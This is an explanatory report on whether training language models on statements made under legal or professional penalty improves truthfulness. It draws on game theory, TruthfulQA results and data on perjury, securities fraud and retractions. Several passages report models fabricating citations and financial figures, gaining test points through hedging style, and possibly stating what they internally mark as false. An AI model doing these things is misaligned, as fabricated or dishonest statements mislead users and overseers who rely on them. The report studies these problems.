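# Does pretraining on statements made under accountability change model truthfulness?

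## Accountable statements, cheap talk and truthful models

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting a very large body of human writing, piece by piece. Some of that writing is accountable text, which comes from people who faced a legal, financial or professional penalty if what they said was false, such as witnesses under oath, company officers who certify accounts, and scientists who have to correct published errors. Much of the rest is closer to what economists call cheap talk, statements that people can make freely and without penalty if they turn out false. Developers choose the mixture of text that a model learns from, so it would be useful to know whether a larger share of accountable text makes a model's statements more accurate and its confidence a better guide to how often it is right.

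The same person can produce both accountable statements and cheap talk. In Whole Foods Market's *Section 906 CEO Certification*, attached to the grocery chain's annual report for the year ending 26 September 2004, chief executive John Mackey certified under a federal criminal statute that the report fully complied with securities law. Over the same period, Mackey was posting on Yahoo Finance's Whole Foods message board as "Rahodeb". According to Fortune's *Ripping up the rules of online behavior* (2007), Rahodeb praised the stock, predicted it would keep performing well and bashed competitors. One post said shares in Wild Oats, a rival chain, had "no value and no future". Boing Boing's *Whole Foods CEO caught bashing Wild Oats stock on Yahoo forums* (2007) reprinted that remark alongside the $565 million that Whole Foods later agreed to pay for the company.

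The posts carried some risk. Farrell and Davidson (2007), in *CEO chats may doom Whole Foods deal*, thought it unclear whether Mackey had broken any securities law. But the only consequence Fortune mentions from before Mackey was identified is a lost bet with another poster, which he honoured by leaving the message board.

### What a listener can learn from cheap talk

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information an informed speaker can pass to a listener who must act on it, when their interests differ and statements carry no penalty. In the simplest version, a company's true value x lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An investor wants an estimate equal to x. A promoter who knows x wants the investor's estimate to equal x + b, where b measures the conflict of interest. Each loses the square of the difference between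 the investor's actual estimate and the one they wanted.

Exact figures cannot survive in this setting. If the investor believed them, the promoter would add b to every one. What can survive is a small vocabulary of broad messages, each covering an interval of values. On hearing a message, the investor's best estimate is the midpoint of its interval. A promoter whose x sits exactly on the border between two intervals must find the two messages equally attractive, so x + b has to fall halfway between the two midpoints. It follows that each interval is wider than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the lowest has width w, the widths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b. That total must equal 1, and w is positive only if

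2N(N − 1)b < 1.

The number of distinguishable messages is at most the largest N that meets this condition. With b = 0.05, the limit is three, because the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four. The promoter can in effect say "poor" for values below about 0.13, "fair" up to about 0.47, and "good" for everything above, which is more than half the range. With b = 0.01, seven messages are possible. With b = 0.25, there is only one, which carries no information. Dean (2017) derives the same condition in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, with the bias on the listener's side, and adds that there is always an equilibrium in which the speaker babbles and the listener ignores the message.

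In this model, the investor knows what the promoter wants and discounts the message accordingly, so the harm comes from vagueness, not deception. A reader who doesn't know the speaker's interest lacks this protection, and so does a language model trained on the text without any clue to who wrote it.

### Adding a penalty

Suppose a lie gains the speaker g, the penalty if someone detects it is F, and the chance of detection is p. A speaker who weighs only the expected payoff will refrain when

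p × F > g.

If a lie gains its author 10 and carries a penalty of 100 with a 5 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty is 5 and the expected profit is 5. The break-even chance of detection is 10 per cent, or about 9 per cent if a caught liar also forfeits the gain. Even a penalty ten times the gain therefore fails to deter lying in this example. Knowing that a penalty exists reveals rather little about how reliable a document is unless one also knows how often anybody checks and what the author stood to gain.

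*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a penalty of this general kind to Crawford and Sobel's model. The penalty grows with the size of the lie and is multiplied by an intensity k. When k is zero, the model reduces to cheap talk. For any positive k, speakers with low values reveal those values through their claims, while speakers with high values bunch together on the highest messages. Almost all speakers exaggerate, despite the penalty and although the listener sees through it, because listeners expect inflation and a speaker who told the plain truth would seem worse than they are. Kartik's example is a brokerage analyst whose firm has an underwriting relationship with a company and who tends to recommend its stock too warmly. The outcome approaches plain truth-telling only as k grows without limit.

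On this account, accountable text should be more informative than message-board posts but still somewhat slanted. Authors who cannot safely lie can often still leave things out. The degree of slant depends on the penalty for lying, how closely statements are checked and how much the author stands to gain by misleading readers, all of which vary a great deal between a court, a stock exchange and a journal.

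### What next-token training rewards

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a modern language model. Software cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to raise that probability. After many repetitions, the result is a base model, which continues a passage the way similar passages continued in the training text.

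Continued pretraining applies the same procedure to an existing model with a new body of text, such as a collection of court opinions. Post-training comes last and turns the base model into an assistant through worked examples, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for good answers.

The pretraining loss rewards a model for predicting its training text, whether or not that text is true. If the text contains 100 otherwise identical passages about breaking a mirror, of which 70 go on to promise seven years of bad luck and 30 mention glass on the floor, the model minimises its loss by giving the superstition a probability of 0.7, and a better model gets closer to that figure. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) made this argument about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which did give the bad-luck answer. The paper argued that GPT-3 probably repeated common misconceptions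 because it was good at its training task. Pretraining also favours truth indirectly, because learning the facts helps a model predict what people who know them will write, but this effect is limited by the share of the text that such people wrote.

If the model copies its sources, one remedy is to change the sources. Evans and colleagues proposed giving more weight to textbooks, academic papers, legal texts and discussions by scientists, and less to unreliable material. They offered this as a direction for research and did not test it.

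Even a model trained on a perfectly accurate collection would make some errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a lower bound on the errors of a base model whose training text contains no falsehoods. They turn the model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, apart from correction terms that are usually small. The classifier can do well on facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling, but birthdays follow no pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

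A model could escape the bound by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then imitate its training text poorly. Court transcripts and company filings are full of names, dates and amounts that probably appear in only one document, so a model trained on accountable text may be especially prone to errors of this sort. Such training could plausibly reduce the other sort, falsehoods that a model repeats because many people wrote them down.

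### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

A better training mixture might improve a model's truthfulness, its honesty or the accuracy of its beliefs, which are easily confused. Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it believes everything it states, and undeluded if everything it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. In practice, truthfulness and honesty come in degrees, so truthfulness is how far a model's statements match the facts, and honesty is how far they match what the model itself represents as true.

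A statement can be honest without being truthful when the speaker's belief is wrong. Evans and colleagues imagine a company spokesperson who repeats something she believes but her colleagues know to be false. She is honest, but the public still receives a falsehood. They worry that the same could happen with a machine if training rewards it both for making false statements and for saying what it believes. The system could satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehoods. More ordinarily, a model that repeats the mirror superstition because it has absorbed it as fact is honest but wrong. If its internal workings mark the claim as false and it repeats it because people usually do, it is also dishonest. It is difficult to determine what a model "believes", and Evans and colleagues take no firm position on how to do so, which is one reason they prefer truthfulness as a standard.

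The distinction matters for accountable text because legal penalties for lying mainly encourage speakers to be honest. Evans and colleagues point out that these penalties often depend partly on an intention to deceive. A sincere witness who misremembers the colour of a car therefore has little to fear, and the transcript will contain the wrong colour.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. The confidence may be a figure the model states or a probability computed from its outputs. Calibration does not require much knowledge. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but not very useful. Cautious language does not guarantee calibration either. A model that learned to write "to the best of my recollection" before every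 claim would not have learned which claims need that caution.

### TruthfulQA and its weaknesses

Much of the evidence on training text and truthfulness comes from a single test. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. It tests for "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers that are likely given the training text. A model can also answer falsely because it has not learned that text well enough, as when GPT-3 gave 14812 as the answer to 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643).

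Lin and colleagues wrote 437 of the questions by testing drafts on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently got right, then wrote 380 more without that filter. The best model they tested answered 58 per cent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 per cent for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in a question to make it ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, which suggests that the misconceptions themselves caused most of the larger models' difficulty with the original questions.

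In the main version of the test, a model writes its own answer and a human judge decides whether it asserts anything false. "No comment" passes, so Lin and colleagues also scored how informative the answers were. The 58 per cent fell to 21 per cent when answers had to be both true and informative. Anyone testing a model trained on guarded testimony needs this combined score, because evasive answers alone would raise the score for truthfulness.

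Many researchers use the cheaper multiple-choice version. In its original form, the tester computes the probability the model gives to each reference answer instead of asking it to pick one. The score is the true answers' share of the total probability. If two true answers have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 and the false ones add up to 0.07, the score is 0.3. A variant called MC1 compares one true answer with four or five false ones and gives credit only if the true one has the highest probability.

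Some of the test's faults are minor. An outside checker disagreed with 7 per cent of a sample of the reference answers, and Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these disagreements were the checker's errors. The multiple-choice format has caused more concern because testers began showing models all the options at once, which lets a model find the right answer by eliminating paraphrases of the same wrong one. In January 2025 the test's makers responded with *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, which pairs one true answer with one false answer. Nearly all models scored higher on the pairs than on the longer lists, so the makers concluded that models had not been exploiting the extra options much and that earlier results were probably sound.

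The correct answer in these pairs can also often be identified without the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to choose between the two answers without seeing the question, and it was right on 83 per cent of pairs held back from training. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, reached 68.9 per cent with a simple statistical classifier that used six surface features of the answers, including length, negation and hedging. These results show that a model could gain points through style, but they do not prove that models which see the question do so.

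That possibility matters more than usual here, because accountable text has its own style and is often hedged. A model that had only learned to sound cautious might look more truthful on the pairs. The size of this risk is uncertain. Most of the signal comes from negation. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25 per cent of the true answers open with a negation, against 6 per cent of the false ones. Dropping the hedging feature lowered the classifier's score by less than one percentage point. Namjoo and colleagues also released a cleaned set of 476 pairs on which the six features do barely better than chance. The ranking of 14 models on the cleaned set stayed close to the original one (a rank correlation of 0.915). This is reassuring for comparisons between very different models, but less so for two versions of one model that differ only in some of their training text,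 where the gap may be a couple of points.

General ability also affects the score. Larger models no longer do worse, even among base models, and TruthfulQA now reports that the most capable systems often score highest. It still sees a separate effect of post-training, since base models score well below assistants of similar ability. This complicates experiments on training text, because adding any good source may teach a model more facts, and that alone can raise its score.

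## Three answers and where they disagree

Suppose developers add many company filings and court papers to a model's training text, and the model then gives fewer false answers. One explanation, which this report calls the accuracy view, is that the new text simply contained more true statements than the text it replaced. The source view is that the model learned from the new text what reliable speakers are like, and now answers more as they would. The style view is that the new text mainly changed the model's vocabulary, formality and phrasing, along with its knowledge of business and law, and did little for its truthfulness.

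All three answers could be partly right, but they have different implications for a developer. If the accuracy view is right, any equally accurate text would work as well, whoever wrote it. On the source view, it also matters whether a model can recognise the authors as reliable.

### The accuracy view

The proposal by Evans and colleagues to favour reliable sources belongs here. They wanted training text that was more factually accurate and more explanatory, and suggested labelling statements as true or false. Their paper discusses laws against perjury and fraud at length but does not cite them as a reason to prefer legal texts.

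Wang and Levy (2024), in *BeanCounter*, do make the argument from penalties. Their dataset consists of documents that companies and investment funds file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. They expect these to be more factual than web text because chief executives and finance officers must certify them, and because false filings expose a firm to lawsuits and to civil and criminal penalties. Firms also rely on filings to reach investors, so they have a reason to communicate well. Combined with the point about imitation from Evans and colleagues, the case runs as follows:

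1. A model trained to predict text tends to reproduce what the text asserts, whether or not it is true.
2. People who face penalties for falsehood, and who need readers to rely on them, make fewer false statements.
3. Enough of their writing exists to change a training mixture. BeanCounter holds about 159 billion tokens, and less than 0.1 per cent of it appears in C4, a widely used collection of web text.
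4. A model trained on more of this writing will therefore make fewer false statements about the subjects it covers.

Courts also assume that penalties improve accuracy. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), the United States District Court for the District of Minnesota quoted an earlier ruling that signing under penalty of perjury has "a meaningful effect on truth-telling and reliability". Yet in that case Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor and an expert on misinformation, had signed a declaration under penalty of perjury that cited two articles that did not exist. OpenAI's GPT-4o had generated the citations. Hancock usually checked citations with reference software when writing academic articles but had not done so here. The judge accepted that the mistake was innocent but still excluded his testimony. One case is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that people may not check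 carefully even when the penalty is severe.

Wang and Levy's point about certification also applies to less of their dataset than it might seem to. Certificates like the one John Mackey signed for Whole Foods accompany periodic reports. Congress introduced them in 2002, but the dataset goes back to 1996. Annual and quarterly reports with their attachments make up 22.6 billion of the 159 billion tokens, or about 14 per cent. Much of the rest, such as notices of one-off events, carries legal liability for falsehood but no such certificate. Wang and Levy also warn that a filing can comply with the rules and still be subtly misleading.

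### The source view

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes an imaginary encyclopaedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another, and the rest believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has a single author and no byline. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small network to predict them. The articles the network produced contradicted one another, but 64 per cent of them were consistent with one of the two coherent kinds of author. A simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal state partway through an article, with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for one kind of author, the network produced that author's propositions 89 per cent of the time.

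Nothing in this experiment tells the network which authors are right. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest how a model might get that far. No author is reliable on every subject, but reliable authors may resemble one another. The BBC and the New York Times, for example, share a formal style and many beliefs. A model could group such authors into a persona, which is a cluster of authors with shared features that it can infer from text and imitate. Applied to accountable text, the argument becomes:

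1. Most documents come from authors with fairly coherent beliefs, so a model that predicts them well must infer who is likely to be writing.
2. The inferred author then shapes what the model writes next.
3. Authors who are usually right, even about different subjects, share features that let a model treat them as one persona.
4. Accountable authors are usually right and easy to recognise, so training on their writing will strengthen this persona and make the model more truthful, including on subjects they never discuss.

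Andreas argues that models infer the author of a text, and Joshi and colleagues add that authors can share a persona. Neither discusses penalties, so extending their mechanism to statements made under accountability still needs its own evidence.

A prompting experiment on TruthfulQA gives the mechanism some support. Lin and colleagues introduced the questions with a passage in which a "Professor Smith" answered after careful deliberation. Andreas reports that this raised the share of truthful answers from roughly 38 to 58 per cent, while a passage full of conspiracy theories lowered it to less than 20 per cent. The professor's passage contained no facts relevant to the test questions, so the model must already have been able to produce the better answers. But it also described his wish to be truthful, which may have worked as an instruction. The score fell sharply once answers also had to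 be informative, so some of the gain probably came from caution.

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the features that distinguish reliable authors could be spurious. If the main feature is formality, a liar who writes formally would also count as reliable.

### The style view

No author cited here defends the style view as a position about accountable text. It draws on reservations and findings from several works, including Wang and Levy's own caution that filings differ substantially from the web in content and style. Repetition is one difference: duplicates account for about 9 per cent of the tokens in annual reports and 23 per cent in notices of one-off events. Length is another. The credit agreement attached to American Airlines' 2016 annual report contains about as much text as the report itself. A proponent could argue:

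1. Accountable text differs from ordinary web text in subject, formality, repetition and length, as well as in accuracy.
2. Stock phrases recur across thousands of documents, so next-token training teaches them far more readily than one-off sums and dates.
3. A model can therefore learn the phrasing without learning the facts that belong in it.
4. Any change after training on accountable text may come from these other differences, unless an experiment holds them constant.

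There is good evidence that a model can learn the style of good answers without learning to match their content. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined models trained to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked these models' answers because they were fluent, confident and well structured. But the models did no better than their base models on standard benchmarks, and their answers were less factual than ChatGPT's.

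Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, found that training on financial prose made a model much more likely to invent figures. They further trained a small assistant model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, on about 1,000 synthetic examples written in the style of financial reports, then had the original and retrained models summarise 240 passages. The share of summaries containing invented sums of money rose from 5.4 to 82.5 per cent. The retrained model often inserted stock figures, such as "USD 3.3 billion", regardless of the passage's content. Adding financial questions and arithmetic exercises to the training raised the rate to 90.8 per cent, so better number skills did not teach the model when to leave numbers out.

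This suggests that form without substance can do harm, but it is only indirect evidence about accountable text. Nobody had certified the synthetic examples, and a short round of fine-tuning on a narrow task may do damage that pretraining on billions of tokens of real filings would not.

AI models fabricate legal material in ordinary use. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a public database of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving such material. More than 800 of the decisions involve licensed lawyers. Invented cases can evidently look real enough to end up in court papers. The count does not show how often models invent cases or whether training on more legal text changes that rate.

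### Predictions that separate the views

A small calculation shows where the accuracy and source views part. Suppose a model continues a passage about a broken mirror as a reliable speaker would with probability q, and otherwise as an unreliable one would. Reliable speakers in its training text give the true outcome with frequency a, and the others with frequency b. The chance of a true continuation is

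qa + (1 − q)b.

With q = 0.2, a = 0.9 and b = 0.15, this comes to 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30, which matches the earlier example in which 30 of 100 mirror passages were true.

On the accuracy view, the share of statements about mirrors that are true is what matters. If developers add 100 more mirror passages, 90 of them true, that share rises to 120 out of 200, or 60 per cent. On the source view, the new text need not mention mirrors. If it raises q from 0.2 to 0.6, the chance of a true continuation becomes 0.54 + 0.06, also 60 per cent. A test on a subject that the new text covers therefore might not distinguish the two views. On a subject it never mentions, the figure stays at 30 per cent on the accuracy view and rises to 60 per cent on the source view. On the style view it also stays near 30 per cent, though the model may state the superstition in better prose.

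This prediction follows from the source view only if the rest of the training text contains the truth about mirrors, because a persona can only help a model choose among answers it can produce. Joshi and colleagues say their hypothesis implies that truthfulness would not carry over to contexts where the training data held no true statements. They also exclude facts that a model makes up, so a stronger persona might reduce superstitions without reducing invented birthdays.

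The persona must also be active when an ordinary person asks an ordinary question. A model might learn that people are careful in securities filings and apply this only to text that looks like a securities filing. Then q would rise for formal documents but stay at 0.2 for a casual question about mirrors. Evans and colleagues similarly thought that a system like GPT-3, if trained to be truthful on scholarly questions about politics, might fail in a heated Twitter argument or on number theory, although they expected more advanced systems to do better. A distinctive register may therefore make accountable authors easy to recognise but also confine the benefit to documents like theirs.

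Tests on subjects that the new text never mentions cannot distinguish the accuracy view from the style view, since neither predicts a gain there. To distinguish them, developers would need comparison texts that keep some of the new text's properties and change others.

| Experiment | Accuracy view | Source view | Style view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask everyday questions on subjects the accountable text never mentions | Little change | More true answers, if the persona carries over | Little change in truth, more formal wording |
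| Train a second model on less accurate text with the same subjects and register | Accountable text does better on those subjects | Accountable text does better more widely, if the model can tell the authors apart | Little difference in truthfulness |
| Rewrite the accountable text in casual prose, keeping its facts | The gain remains | The gain shrinks, if formality marked the reliable authors | The formal tone goes, subject knowledge remains |

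Even these experiments would not isolate accountability. The threat of a fine or a prison sentence can affect a model only by changing what authors write. The cleanest test would compare what the same people write about the same subjects with and without a penalty. Mackey wrote under both conditions, in certified reports and on Yahoo's message board, but the test would need thousands of such authors.

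Such a test would also need more than one pair of models. A difference between two models could reflect a temporary swing during pretraining instead of the text that developers added. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave models examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then asked about common misconceptions and about claims that sound wrong but are right, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Versions of the same model saved at different points in pretraining swung between judging claims by whether they were true and by whether they sounded true. On a related arithmetic test, one model's accuracy fell from 81 per cent to zero and recovered within about 40 billion tokens of training.

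The dispute therefore turns on several matters of fact:

- **The accuracy of the sources.** The accuracy view needs accountable text to be more often true than the text it replaces, and what its authors leave out could mislead a model even when every sentence is correct.
- **Learning whom to believe.** The source view needs models to pick out reliable authors by features that go beyond topic, and to draw on them when answering everyday questions.
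- **Truth inside the model.** If a model's internal separation of true from false statements merely follows the vocabulary of reliable writers, the source view collapses into the style view. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports a separation that does not depend on vocabulary but takes longer to emerge.
- **Changes to the mixture.** Gains from adding accountable text count for more if they exceed the gains from other text on similar subjects. Chicago Booth's *Specialized Data Could Improve AI*, an article from the business school where Wang and Levy work, credits BeanCounter with "higher accuracy", but the tasks it describes are spotting names and judging the tone of financial sentences.
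- **Survival in the finished assistant.** Post-training could preserve a gain in truthfulness, erase it or make it redundant, and a more truthful model need not be better calibrated or more honest.

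## How accurate and how selective statements made under penalty are

Directly measuring the accuracy of testimony, company filings and scientific papers would require checking a random sample of statements against the facts. This is seldom possible for what a witness saw or what a finance chief knew. The available evidence is rougher and covers what the rules punish, how often anyone enforces them, and how many errors people find when they have a strong reason to look.

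### Testimony

The U.S. Code's *Perjury* (2024) chapter makes it a crime to wilfully state under oath "any material matter which he does not believe to be true". According to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024), the maximum sentence is five years, and a statement is material if it could influence the body that hears it, whether or not it did. The oldest federal perjury statute has a two-witness rule, which stops prosecutors from relying on one person's word against the defendant's. Congress left that rule out of a 1970 statute that covers federal courts and grand juries.

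Under these requirements, many false sworn statements carry no penalty. A witness who lies about something immaterial to the proceeding has not committed perjury, and neither has one who is simply mistaken. Prosecutors must show that the witness knew the statement was false, and the Department of Justice's *Elements Of Perjury* distinguishes this from confusion, mistake and faulty memory.

The threat of punishment doesn't prevent sincere mistakes, which can be serious. Mistaken eyewitnesses were involved in well over half of the US convictions that DNA evidence later overturned, and many of those witnesses were certain. The threat of prison could not have corrected them, because they believed what they said. This share isn't an error rate for eyewitnesses, since it counts only wrongful convictions, mostly for crimes in which a stranger left biological traces.

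A witness can also mislead without saying anything false. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer at a bankruptcy hearing asked a film producer whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for about six months, but didn't mention that he had also had a personal account there for nearly five years. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out his perjury conviction because his answer was literally true. The justices thought it was the lawyer's job to notice the evasion and press him.

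Much of the court text a developer would collect isn't sworn. A separate federal statute punishes false statements to government agencies even without an oath, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it exempts what parties and their lawyers submit to a judge. Judges can fine lawyers who mislead them, and bar authorities can discipline those lawyers, but the purpose of a brief is still to argue one side. Judges who write opinions risk reversal on appeal but not punishment.

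Prosecutions for perjury are rare. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Individuals Sentenced Under Each Chapter Two Guideline* shows that federal judges sentenced about 62,000 people in fiscal 2025, 13 of them mainly under the guideline for perjury and witness bribery. TRAC, a centre at Syracuse University that collects federal records, counted two prosecutions and eight convictions under the general perjury statute in fiscal 2026, as of May. Neither count includes state courts, which hear most American trials.

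Judges more often punish lying indirectly. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Individuals Receiving Chapter Three Guideline Adjustments* reports that in fiscal 2025, 1,355 people, or 2.2 per cent of those sentenced, faced a longer guideline range for obstructing justice. Obstruction includes perjury, but also conduct such as destroying evidence. The increase applies only to convicted defendants, so a witness who is not on trial does not risk it by lying.

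A reference article from EBSCO, a company that runs academic databases, reports that perjury may be among the most frequently committed felonies in the United States and among the least prosecuted. The low prosecution rate is plausible, but the frequency of perjury is harder to assess, because few prosecutions could mean either that many lies go unpunished or that few witnesses lie. The earlier inequality suggests that prosecution alone would be a weak deterrent, since the chance of detection is so small. Cross-examination may matter more, because an opposing lawyer who has read the documents tries to expose false testimony in front of the jury, and a witness who is caught can lose the case that same week.

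### Company filings

Company officers who certify false reports face longer maximum sentences than witnesses who lie under oath. The U.S. Code requires officers to certify their company's periodic reports. Its *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021) sets a maximum of 10 years in prison for an officer who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules, and 20 years and a $5 million fine for one who does so wilfully. The provision comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Like the perjury statutes, it does not apply to false statements made in good faith.

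The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour that protects companies from private lawsuits over forecasts and other forward-looking statements. A company qualifies if it labels the forecast as forward-looking and includes meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if investors cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. The safe harbour doesn't cover financial statements. A single annual report can therefore contain an audited revenue figure that is fully subject to legal penalties and, a few pages away, a sales forecast that is not much riskier to make than a statement with no penalty for being false.

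Enforcement varies a lot from year to year. Randall (2026), in *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*, reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began 16 actions against public companies and their subsidiaries in the fiscal year ending September 2026, down from 56 the year before and 68 in fiscal 2022. Half of the 16 involved allegations about reporting and disclosure. No defendant admitted guilt, and 37 per cent of those who settled paid nothing. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* also reports a drop in calendar year 2025, when the SEC began 10 accounting and auditing actions, a fifth of the average for the previous eight years.

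The SEC (2026) reports that it still brought 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2026, and its leaders say they now care more about serious fraud and individual wrongdoers than about the number of cases. Investors can also sue, and historically they have done so more often than the SEC has acted. But although reports from 2022 and 2026 carry the same certificate, the risk of being penalized for a false statement is not quite the same. Frauds tend to surface late, so it will be years before anyone can tell whether companies have responded by misreporting more.

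The best evidence on how much fraud goes undetected comes from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large US listed companies, after the Enron scandal broke in late 2001. Its former clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and short sellers had strong reasons to examine their accounts. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compared these companies with others of similar size. It counted only frauds that had begun before the scandal, which the extra scrutiny could not have deterred.

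If Andersen's clients had been no more prone to fraud than other companies, any excess of revealed frauds among them must come from the scrutiny. Frauds emerged at about three times the rate, so in ordinary times at most a third come to light. The share of companies committing fraud then follows from

share committing fraud = share committing fraud and caught ÷ chance of being caught.

Dyck and colleagues estimate that an average of 10 per cent of large public companies commit fraud each year, with a range of 7 to 14 per cent. This includes fraud that is never exposed. For example, if 3 per cent of companies are committing fraud that is later exposed, and one fraud in three is exposed, then 9 per cent are committing fraud. Using a broader measure, restatements of accounts for reasons other than clerical error, they estimate that 41 per cent of companies misrepresent their finances in an average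 year.

These figures could be too low or too high. Even the scrutiny of Andersen's clients must have missed some frauds, which would make the true share larger. The estimate of how many frauds come to light also depends on what counts as fraud. It is 29 per cent for frauds that auditors exposed and 52 per cent for misconduct that led to an SEC accounting release, and using the higher figure gives a much lower estimate of hidden fraud. The companies settled out of court, so nobody proved intent. If Andersen's clients had been unusually dishonest, the method would overstate how much fraud went undetected elsewhere, although the earlier research that Dyck and colleagues cite found no such difference. *Fraud Power Laws* cites a separate estimate that between 10 and 22 per cent of firms misreport each year.

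The dates are a bigger limitation for this question. The Andersen data run from 1997 to 2005, and most measures of fraud peak around 2000, before officers had to certify anything. The data come from a system with audits, lawsuits and an active regulator, but they can't show how accurate certified reports are now.

The 41 per cent figure is a share of companies, not of statements. If each annual report makes 2,000 factual statements, and 41 per cent of reports contain 20 false ones each, then about 0.4 per cent of all the statements are false (0.41 × 20 ÷ 2,000). The 2,000 and the 20 are invented, but almost any plausible numbers give a small share. Misreporting can therefore be widespread even if nearly all statements in the reports are accurate. However, the false statements tend to be about what matters most to a reader, such as revenue and profit.

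### Scientific papers

For most scientists, the penalty for a false paper is professional. A journal can correct the paper or retract it, which means telling readers not to rely on it anymore. A researcher who fabricates data can also lose a job or a grant, and very occasionally faces a criminal case.

Journals retract papers whose findings are unreliable, whether the cause was fraud or an honest mistake, whereas a perjury prosecution requires proof of intent. In principle, this makes scientific penalties a better match for truthfulness than legal ones, which mostly encourage honesty.

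Journals retract very few papers. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) counts 1,657 retracted research articles for 2024 in Scopus, a large database of publications, and about 3.04 million published ones, or roughly one retraction per 1,800 articles. The share will grow, because journals can take years to act, but it will remain far below the share of papers with something wrong in them. Corrections are more common than retractions, though journals record them less consistently.

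A retraction does not always mean that the findings were false. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) tallied the reasons journals gave for about 12,650 retractions. Journals cited errors or unreliable results in 27 per cent of the notices, paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) or rigged peer review in 22 per cent, and falsified or fabricated data in only 7 per cent. Some notices concerned plagiarism or duplicate publication, and a plagiarised paper may still be accurate.

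Repeating experiments gives a better idea of how much published science is wrong. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 psychology studies. Statistically significant results appeared in 97 per cent of the originals but only 36 per cent of the repeats. A failed repeat doesn't prove that the original was false, and psychology may be worse than other fields. But the gap between a 64 per cent failure rate and a retraction rate of one in 1,800 is too large to put down to psychology alone.

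The three genres have different weaknesses. Filings probably contain the smallest share of false statements, but some of those are important and hard to spot. Testimony includes honest errors that penalties can't prevent. Scientific papers can report their data accurately and still reach conclusions that don't hold up, and few authors are ever penalized for this. Despite these weaknesses, most filings, testimony and papers are probably more accurate than anonymous message board posts. But the relevant comparison for a developer is with the text these would replace, which may be an encyclopaedia or a textbook.

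### How penalties select what people say

A rule that punishes falsehood but permits silence affects which truths people write down. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, analysed a manager who cannot lie but can stay silent. Suppose a company's value x lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the manager knows x half the time. A manager who knows x can reveal it or stay silent, while one who doesn't know x must stay silent and cannot prove they don't know it. Investors price the company at its expected value given what they have heard, and the manager wants a high price.

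Silence might mean ignorance or bad news, and investors can't tell which, so they give every silent company the same price, t. An informed manager will speak only if x is higher than t. Half of all companies are then silent because the manager doesn't know x, and their average value is 0.5. A further t/2 are silent because the manager is hiding a value below t, and their average value is t/2. The price has to equal the average value of all the silent companies:

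t = (0.5 × 0.5 + t/2 × t/2) ÷ (0.5 + t/2).

This simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. The values that managers disclose are all true, but they range from 0.414 to 1 and average 0.707, while the average company is worth 0.5.

Investors in this model are right on average, because they assign lower values to companies that stay silent. A language model that learns from the disclosures is in a worse position, because its training data includes text only from the 29 per cent of companies whose managers disclosed, unless somebody else has written about the others. The problem shrinks as ignorance becomes a less plausible excuse for silence. If managers knew x 90 per cent of the time, the cut-off would drop to about 0.24 and the average disclosed value to 0.62.

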